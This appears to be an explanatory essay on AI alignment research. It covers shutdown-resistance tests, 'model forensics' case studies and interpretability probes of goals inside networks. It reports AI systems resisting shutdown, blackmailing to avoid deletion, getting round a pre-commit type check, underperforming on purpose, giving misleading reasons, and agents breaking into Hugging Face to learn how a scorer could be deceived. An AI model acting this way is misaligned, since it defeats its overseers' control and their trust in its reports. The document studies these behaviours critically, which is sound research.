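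Besides changing the priority, the clarified instructions told Gemini to keep fetching problems, because it had sometimes stopped doing anything, apparently in a mistaken attempt to accept a shutdown. Some of the increase from 84% to 100% may have come from telling the model how to comply. The test with the shutdown at the end avoids this ambiguity because it kept the original instructions and removed only the conflict with the task.

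Given the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had refined the wording on Gemini, so this was a useful check that it worked on other models. At the 95% confidence level, zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero failures in 500 runs with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified environment.

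### Two sets of clearer instructions

Palisade had also made its instructions clearer, and some models still resisted. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it worked less well than their own wording, so the difference in wording explains at least part of the disagreement.

A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tested DeepMind's wording in Palisade's environment, using Palisade's measure. The model, o4-mini, resisted in about 15% of 100 runs when the system prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Palisade had reported 23.4%, and the difference could be due to chance. The model did not resist in any of 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. That result covers only one model, and it doesn't show which part of the new wording mattered, because the project changed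 the system prompt, the user's message and the way the problems were presented.

Another tester reran Palisade's code with a scoring rule. The model would earn points for the user's task until a shutdown warning arrived, and after that only if the shutdown happened. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown and codex-mini avoided it once. When he added a warning that the model would never run again, o4-mini avoided the shutdown twice and the other two never did. We would expect these results if the models were trying to complete whatever counted as the task, although he had used two of the models to refine the wording.

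Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's reply to the argument about ambiguity: "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions." Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that this is a concern, because nobody can write instructions for every situation in advance. They see it mainly as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that a model controlling a robot resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown once again made resistance less common, but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

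### How strong could a wish to survive be?

We can put the tests on a common scale by supposing that a model gives weight $t$ to finishing its task, $s$ to staying in operation and $i$ to an instruction to allow the shutdown. It resists when

$$t + s > i$$

If there is no instruction, $i$ is zero and the model resists whenever $t$ or $s$ is positive, so we can't tell from Palisade's high initial rates which weight is responsible. When the shutdown comes after the task, $t$ is zero, so compliance shows that $s$ is less than $i$. When the instruction has priority, $i$ is larger, and compliance shows only that $i$ exceeds $t + s$.

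These results put an upper limit on the wish to survive, but they fit no wish at all just as well as a weak one. If Gemini cared about survival, the warning that it would be wiped should have increased $s$. Gemini still complied, so any increase was too small to outweigh the clear instruction.

Even the upper limit holds only if the model believed the threat. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that Gemini may have understood that the test was contrived and its existence wasn't at risk. If so, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat, just as staying calm in a fire drill is weak evidence that someone isn't afraid of fires.

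### Protecting the task

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought the explanation missed what was interesting about the behaviour. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish some maths problems has inferred that staying in operation is useful. Philosophers call such a subgoal instrumentally convergent, because agents with almost any final goal have reason to adopt it.

The critic thought that a clear instruction outweighs this reasoning for now without removing it. Developers can forbid unwanted behaviours one at a time but cannot list them all. He expected the reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

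In reply, Nanda distinguished a narrow form of the reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a model tries to prevent shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task. In the general form, training has made the model seek to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. He thought instruction-following and the narrow form explained everything in the experiments. The general form might also be present, but these results were not evidence for it.

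The critic replied that he had not meant to draw this distinction. A model with a different goal in every session could rediscover the value of staying in operation each time, and so behave much as if it had a lasting drive. Nanda considered the difference crucial because developers can add a constraint to the instructions and tell the model to put it first. This should work if the model takes its goals from its instructions, but a model with a goal of its own might ignore the constraint.

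They disagreed mainly about how far such constraints would work, and the shutdown tests can't settle that because the successful instructions mentioned shutdown explicitly. The critic predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have been enough. Someone defending DeepMind's interpretation agreed, because the model wouldn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation.

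Thorstad finds a gap in the general argument. Staying in operation may help with one of a model's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We can predict resistance only if we know all the model's goals and how it weighs them.

### Which explanations are left?

A member of the Palisade team later wrote that he and Nanda had discussed the results, and that both thought the behaviour came substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general wish to survive. He did not regard DeepMind's results as a refutation, because Palisade had never claimed that the models resisted out of a general wish to survive. He also noted that some of the models Palisade tested still resisted when told to put the shutdown instruction above all others.

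A later post by Gerson and Aditya, *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised on, calls the behaviour an artefact of unclear instructions. That is a stronger claim than the original investigation made. Unclear instructions can explain why a model has to choose between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown, but not why it often chooses the task. They also don't explain well why Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs after being told to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

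If Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini believed the threat, the data rule out a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions in this environment. Grok 4 and several other models sometimes resisted shutdown even when explicitly instructed to allow it. A drive to complete tasks remains the best-supported explanation for the resistance, and a suspicion that the shutdown was part of a puzzle probably contributed in some runs. The models may also have a mild preference for survival or be imitating fictional AIs.

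## How can investigators find out why a model acted as it did?

The researchers who studied shutdown resistance learnt most by changing the situation and watching how the models responded. Some of them have since helped turn this approach into a general procedure called model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by its developers, gives the example of a company whose coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to make a program respond faster, in which case a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If the agent meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

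The post calls a harmful action misalignment if the AI system knew it was going against the user's intentions. If the system didn't realise it was causing harm, the post calls the action a mistake, although the deleted code looks the same in both cases.

### Reading first, then testing

In *Model Incrimination* (2026, later retitled *Model Forensics*), Singh, Kroiz and colleagues built six environments in which models do something worrying, and investigated the behaviour in two steps. They first read the model's chain of thought for ideas about what might be driving it. They then worked out what each idea predicted and changed the environment to test that prediction.

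The researchers had no record of the model's true motives, so they relied on agreement between independent experiments. The experiments need different weaknesses, because two that both fail if the model suspects it is being tested are not much better than one.

In one case, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to make a small improvement to a software library. It had to set up an automatic check that runs before anyone saves work to the project, add a marker file, and save that file. The check looks for type errors, such as code that uses text where it needs a number. The library already contained a great many type errors, so the check stopped the model from saving its file. The model could fix them all or go against its instructions by getting round the check. It got round the check in 13% of runs.

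In its chain of thought, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. That suggested laziness, and the researchers tested this idea against two others:

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it will get round the check less often | It did, and the rate fell smoothly |
| The model wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it will sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
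| The model knows the user would object | After getting round the check, it will try to hide what it did | The researchers found no sign of this |

The first result supports laziness as the explanation because the researchers changed only the amount of work. However, fixing many errors is also harder than fixing a few, so a model that doubted its own ability might behave the same way. The second result makes a misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't distinguish laziness from self-doubt.

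In the third test, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. If Kimi were trying to hide its cheating, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors honestly, but it didn't.

How strong this evidence is depends on how often a model that knew the user would object would reveal it. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that Kimi knows this. If a model that knew would reveal it in 90% of such tests, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would reveal it in only 30%, the chance falls to 15%. The 30% figure might be realistic, because the model could have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment,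 but added that they could easily be wrong. They could make the test more informative by first trying it on a model known to conceal things, such as one with a planted objective.

### Several motives at once

In an earlier set of case studies, Aditya and Gerson, two of the same researchers, describe a case where no single motive is enough. They asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking money from investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs, for example by adding a warning to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

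Removing the ethical content from the files reduced whistleblowing from 65% to 35%. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors reduced it by only about ten percentage points. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of these at once.

Testing one factor at a time can mislead. If either of two reasons is enough to make a model act, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an investigator may wrongly dismiss both. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect in the original version, but it did once the researchers had removed several other motives. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) addresses this by varying twelve factors independently, across many combinations and models, and estimating statistically how much each one affects unsanctioned behaviour.

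Aditya and Gerson also changed the recipient of the email. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model acting only on ethics would presumably have told the regulator more often, so they inferred that the recipient's financial stake mattered. The figures would also fit a model that was judging who was entitled to see an internal legal document. An investigator could test which explanation is right by comparing recipients who have a financial stake but no right to see the document with recipients who have the right but no stake.

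### Blackmail and one instruction

Perhaps the best-known example of worrying behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. In one simulated scenario, a model that faces deletion can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that models "independently and intentionally" chose harmful actions. It also said that it had deliberately left them no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical options when they had them.

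According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues re-examined models that blackmail people when threatened with deletion. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed that instruction, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

So the 86% is a poor guide to what the model would do without such encouragement. But the result doesn't rule out self-preservation. The instruction draws attention to the threat of deletion, and a model that wanted to survive might act on that wish less often without the reminder. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation.

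In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues (2025) removed sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", from a model's chain of thought and let the model continue from that point. If the idea came back, they removed it again. It stopped coming back after about one to four removals, sooner than for any other kind of sentence. The self-preservation sentences' effect on the final decision, measured by KL divergence, was only 0.001 to 0.003. If a model would otherwise blackmail Kyle half the time, an effect of that size would change the rate by about two to four percentage points.

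Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. But a sentence about emailing Kyle is already the first step of the blackmail, so we learn little from its influence about why the model blackmails him. In the experiment, the written statements about survival had very little effect, but the threat of deletion could still have affected the model in other ways. An investigator would have to vary the threat itself to find out.

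### What can a model's own account tell us?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually caused the model's behaviour. The blackmail experiment showed that a model can write down a motive that has almost no effect on what it does. A real cause can also be missing from the text. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two models that learnt to cheat reliably during training. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but a Kimi model did not, so an investigator who looked only for such admissions would have missed the Kimi model's cheating.

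The reasoning in a chain of thought can also make it hard to tell what the model knew. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees. Two employees had privately said they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them. Their agents had to explain their choice of task without revealing the secret. Among the agents using open models, 135 pursued this preference, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. In their chains of thought, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim wasn't false.

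If a person did this, we would call it motivated reasoning. It makes misalignment hard to distinguish from mistake, because the distinction depends on whether the system knew what it was doing. Taraz and colleagues avoided the question by labelling deception by behaviour rather than intent. They treated statements of intent in the chain of thought only as supporting evidence, because such statements are not always faithful.

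For model forensics, the chain of thought is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. For example, investigators once gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake web search results that defamed Anthropic, and the model invented other results. This looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic found that the model had taken the fake results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attacks. Few investigators would have thought to test this without seeing how the model interpreted the situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not be enough, because someone would still have to think of the right question.

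Investigators can also ask a model directly about its motives. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and the one it mentioned most often was not the ethical motive, which had the largest effect. Self-reports were more informative in *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026), which concerns models that become broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them back towards good behaviour. The models described themselves as worse after the first training and better after the second, in line with their behaviour. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a post on the same work, gives rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between the harmfulness of the models' outputs, the harmful intent they stated and how harmful they judged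 themselves.

Those correlations don't show that the models were observing their own motives. Training might instead have taught them to play a villain, who would both behave badly and describe himself as bad. The post doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

Single answers are even less reliable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly put the same kind of question to models with narrow harmful training. One model trained on examples of reward hacking said in one answer that it aimed to "assert my dominance", and in another denied having hidden goals. The researchers suspect that the original model's training towards harmless behaviour still had an effect. Both findings can be true, since averages over many answers may follow a model's behaviour even when any one answer is almost useless as evidence.

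### When the model suspects a test

Aditya and Gerson distinguish two ways a model can suspect a test. It may merely notice that the situation seems artificial, or it may work out what the researchers are measuring and adjust its behaviour to get a particular result. They consider the second more damaging, because a model that doesn't know what is being measured has no clear way to influence the result.

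In fewer than 10% of runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that the funding email was probably a test. It blew the whistle about as often in those runs as in the others. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may often have suspected a test without writing it down. Both groups would then include runs where it suspected a test, so their whistleblowing rates could be similar even if suspicion affected its behaviour.

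Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models that recognised which misaligned action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it. Such a model may be playing along with what it takes to be a game. Before accepting that as an excuse, investigators would want to know how well the model can tell games from reality. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AISI incident report in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet.

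Better environments reduce the problem. Gerson and Aditya argue that investigators should put effort into ruling out contrived features, and the later post lists several features that an environment should have. The prompt should not push the model towards the bad action, the user's wishes should be clear, and the model should have an acceptable way to do the task. The blackmail scenario failed to meet at least two of these conditions.

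### Human words for what models do

Words such as "laziness" and "blackmail" come from descriptions of people, and some researchers think they mislead investigators. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. According to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), they argue that both fields relied on anecdotes, saw too many human traits in their subjects and used the language of mental states without enough justification.

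Gupta and colleagues accept descriptions of models in human terms, provided the evidence is as strong as the claim requires. Claiming that an internal goal caused deceptive-looking text requires more evidence than claiming only that a model produced it. They also found that apparently small choices can change the results. When they rescored one set of answers with different AI judges and different rules for borderline cases, the proportion counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. After they trained a model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Researchers who find a similar rate after training a model on harmful material therefore can't assume that the harm in the material caused it.

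Research on animals suggests a way to decide how much to infer from a behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learnt that whining opens the door. We can test this by watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, it is probably repeating a learnt response. A poker player who is bluffing, by contrast, would change her play if she thought her opponent had seen through her.

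Smith and colleagues consider a language model trained to give wrong answers whenever a user is called Alice. They think it is probably carrying out a learnt response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. They propose changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. But they warn that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes or make it play a role.

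Investigators can also use labels that don't imply a mind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) classifies failures by function, such as failing to notice an input, choosing badly between actions or carrying out an action incorrectly. These categories are safer, but they don't distinguish a model that knowingly skipped a required step from one that didn't notice the step, which is what an investigator wants to know.

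The developers of model forensics defend describing models in terms of motivations because such descriptions predict behaviour. They use "motivation" much as Dennett would, to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across a variety of situations. They admit that a model may not have coherent motives at all. One part of a network might produce an action while another represents disapproval of it.

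The explanation that Kimi was lazy partly meets this standard, because it correctly predicted what would happen on one task when there were fewer errors to fix. But calling the model lazy also suggests that it will cut corners in other kinds of work, and investigators would have to test those separately.

### The opposite mistake

Investigators can also be too quick to find an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign cause, including the blackmail, the invented search results and shutdown resistance. But these cases were chosen to make that point, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarming behaviour has a benign cause.

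Some of the explanations are more convincing than others. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading documents about what would follow if it scored too well. It often took the documents as an instruction to underperform, which is a clear misunderstanding. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help an older model solve maths problems, and it often copied in answers to the practice questions. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They concluded that it had shown poor judgement and had not been trying to cheat, but a person who was cheating might also stop if someone kept asking about it.

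In a third case, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions that users would not have approved. Anthropic attributed them to an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals. Such a drive may be less alarming than a wish to do harm, but it is still a motive and could lead the model to take similar risks elsewhere.

In *Why did my model do that*, a discussion of a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed, one of the researchers behind these studies agreed with a critic that investigators should be very careful about concluding that a model is misaligned, and just as careful about concluding that it is merely confused. He still thought confusion was more likely in this case, because two different changes to the environment had each eliminated the behaviour, though neither included an instruction not to underperform.

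Evidence from ordinary use makes it harder to attribute such behaviour entirely to contrived experiments. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, found by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The count includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disregarding an instruction without hiding it, and people post the conversations they find most striking. Each incident would need its own investigation to establish why the model acted as it did.

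A company that mistakes a confused model for a hostile one wastes money and makes the model less useful, while the opposite mistake may lead it to install a simple filter that the model then evades. A capable model with something to hide would also tend to choose actions that it could pass off as mistakes, so innocent explanations may be easiest to find when they are wrong.

### What drove the attack on Hugging Face?

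In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The motive at first seemed obvious. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's account that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. METR reached a different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that marked the agents' work), not by stealing answers.

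The main reason is that the agents could already get the answers. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and produce a secret code as proof. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, but they had found another way to work out the codes. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Stolen codes would therefore have been of little use to them, but knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them deceive it. Their chains of thought and messages to one another fit this explanation.

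METR based its finding on about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators couldn't read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small tests. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

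The attack was misalignment by the definition used in model forensics, because the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. METR found that the agents expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher suggested that this inclination came from training agents to collaborate, but METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

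METR took the first step of the forensic procedure on a very large scale, but it couldn't take the second with the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. If METR is right about the motive, agents with full information about how the scorer worked should have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but nobody could run the model again with that one change to check.

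## Does looking inside a network show what it pursues?

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker game, Alice's call was consistent with two opposite motives. Reading her algorithm might have shown which one she had. Nobody can do that, but researchers with access to a neural network can record every number it computes and change any of them. The numbers have no labels, so the researchers have to work out what they stand for.

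Internal evidence can help because two systems may produce the same outputs in different ways. Suppose two machines each have switches A and B, and each lights a lamp when exactly one switch is on (the XOR function). The first machine checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are, and lights the lamp if only the former is true. The second checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and lights the lamp if it finds either. We can't tell the machines apart by flipping the switches, because they give the same output for all four settings.

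If we open the two machines with both switches on, we find current in both internal wires of the "both" machine and in neither internal wire of the "only" machine. If we then cut the wire that signals that both switches are on, the "both" machine's lamp lights. Cutting an internal wire in the "only" machine leaves its lamp dark.

### Reading activity and changing it

Researchers call the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output activations. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read some quantity from the activations, such as whether there is a wall to an agent's left. A linear probe has a list of weights, $w_k$, for each possible answer $k$. It multiplies the weights by the activations, $g$, and adds up the results:

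$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The output is the answer with the highest score. If the activations are 2 and −1, "wall" (weights 1 and −1) scores 3 and "no wall" (weights −1 and 1) scores −3.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A dashboard camera records the colour of every passing car, but the colours have no effect on how the driver steers. A complicated probe may also compute some of the information itself. If the activations encode a picture of a maze, a large enough probe could learn to find the route even if the network had not.

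To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations while it is running and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They often make this causal intervention by copying in activations from a run on a different input. The results can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes edits that change behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use, and edits that change nothing because another part of the network compensates.

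### Moving the cheese inside a network

One early attempt to find a goal inside a network used an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Using three distances from each maze, they predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps to reach it.

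Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, whose entries correspond to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids that were most active where the cheese was, and replaced them with the ones the network had computed for another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11 grids therefore carry the cheese's location, but also something else that affects the agent's choice.

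Raising one of the 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even with real cheese elsewhere. This worked less well for places far from the agent's path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also have other ways of tracking the cheese.

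Mini and colleagues call these grids goal representations, but an agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent where the cheese was. The edit seems to have made the agent act as though the cheese had moved, without changing what it pursues. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so the edit apparently did not change whatever makes it choose between the cheese and the corner.

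### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the game well and solves more levels when it is made to wait before moving. This looks like planning, but learnt rules of thumb might also produce it.

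They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer of the network, but did far better than probes that read the board itself.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network computed. In some levels, the network seemed to start with a short route that was blocked, then switch to a longer one. The predictions became more accurate while the agent had to stand still for five steps.

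Even so, the activations might predict the agent's moves without causing them. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. Normally the agent chose the short way. To make it choose the long way, they added the probe's own weights to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for answer $k$ by $w_k \cdot w_k$. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size. The table gives the share of levels in which the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

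| Layer edited | Walking, probe's weights | Walking, random weights | Pushing, probe's weights | Pushing, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random weights are averages of five sets that varied widely, so some of those sets must also have pushed the agent off the short route. But the probe's weights worked much better, especially in the third layer. This is good evidence that the agent uses the routes that the probes detect.

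The probe results are also some evidence that the agent is an optimiser in the narrow sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. The evidence is stronger for the search than for the objective, because the probes read the routes but not the standard by which the network prefers one route to another. We infer from where the routes end that the network is trying to put boxes on targets.

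### A language model's map

When an agent takes a bad route, a behavioural test of goal-directedness may not show whether the agent lacks the goal or is mistaken about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations by reading a model's internal map of its surroundings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, grids written as text and asked it to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible.

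The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the grid had no door, so it didn't need the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learnt to associate keys with progress in games.

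They then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. A linear probe identified 39% of the squares in an 11-by-11 grid correctly, while a small neural network identified 76%. The resulting maps were blurred and marked several squares near the goal as the goal, but the best single guess was on average less than two squares from the true position.

Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map:

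| Grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 11 × 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 15 × 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |

Across all grid sizes, about 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness, as when the walker avoids a street she wrongly believes is closed.

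The 58% needs a comparison, because a wrong map can make a bad move look sensible by luck. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so a map with the goal in a random place would make roughly half of a random set of moves look sensible. The model's moves also fit the real grid at least as well as the decoded map, which is odd if the model acts on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, whatever map the model uses.

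After the model had reasoned, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, while their accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards its next action. But by then the model has usually chosen a move in its chain of thought, so the probe may be detecting a decision already in the text.

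Interventions gave much weaker support than they had in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids with different best moves and copied activations from one run to the other. Copying a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 trials. Copying every layer at once did change the move, both for the text of the grid and for the last token before the answer. But copying every layer for the text of the grid is much like showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its map. Arghal and colleagues say establishing a causal link remains an open challenge.

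### Many explanations of one small network

We could easily tell the lamp machines apart because we knew what each wire carried. In a trained network, researchers have to find the corresponding signals, and they may find signals like those of both machines in the same network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations almost exhaustively. They did this in two ways, both based on methods researchers use on larger networks.

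They first removed units and connections to find every circuit, or part of the network, that could compute XOR by itself. There were 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 such readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also started from known algorithms. At least 56 formulas compute XOR, and the researchers searched the network for two of them. To test each possible location, they copied in activations from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 locations that passed every test, including some for each formula. By this standard, the network was running both algorithms.

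Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 with the method that starts with algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

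XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests that could rule out a false explanation. A harder task would allow more tests, but a larger network would also have more places to look for explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem may not affect large language models, but argue that somebody would have to show why.

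Bush and colleagues were able to redirect their agent, and this would be true even if another account of its activations would have worked equally well. But someone who wants to know which of two goals a model has would need to choose between competing accounts of its activations.

### Explanations of networks that have learnt nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

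*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar results for neural networks. In one experiment, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran film reviews through it. A probe could still tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. Even a random network turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so the probe can learn from its own training labels which patterns go with "awful" and which with "wonderful", although the network has learned nothing about films.

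Sparse autoencoders, which helped auditors find a planted objective, can mislead in the same way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In the larger models, these descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

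Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learnt, not that they fail on trained models.

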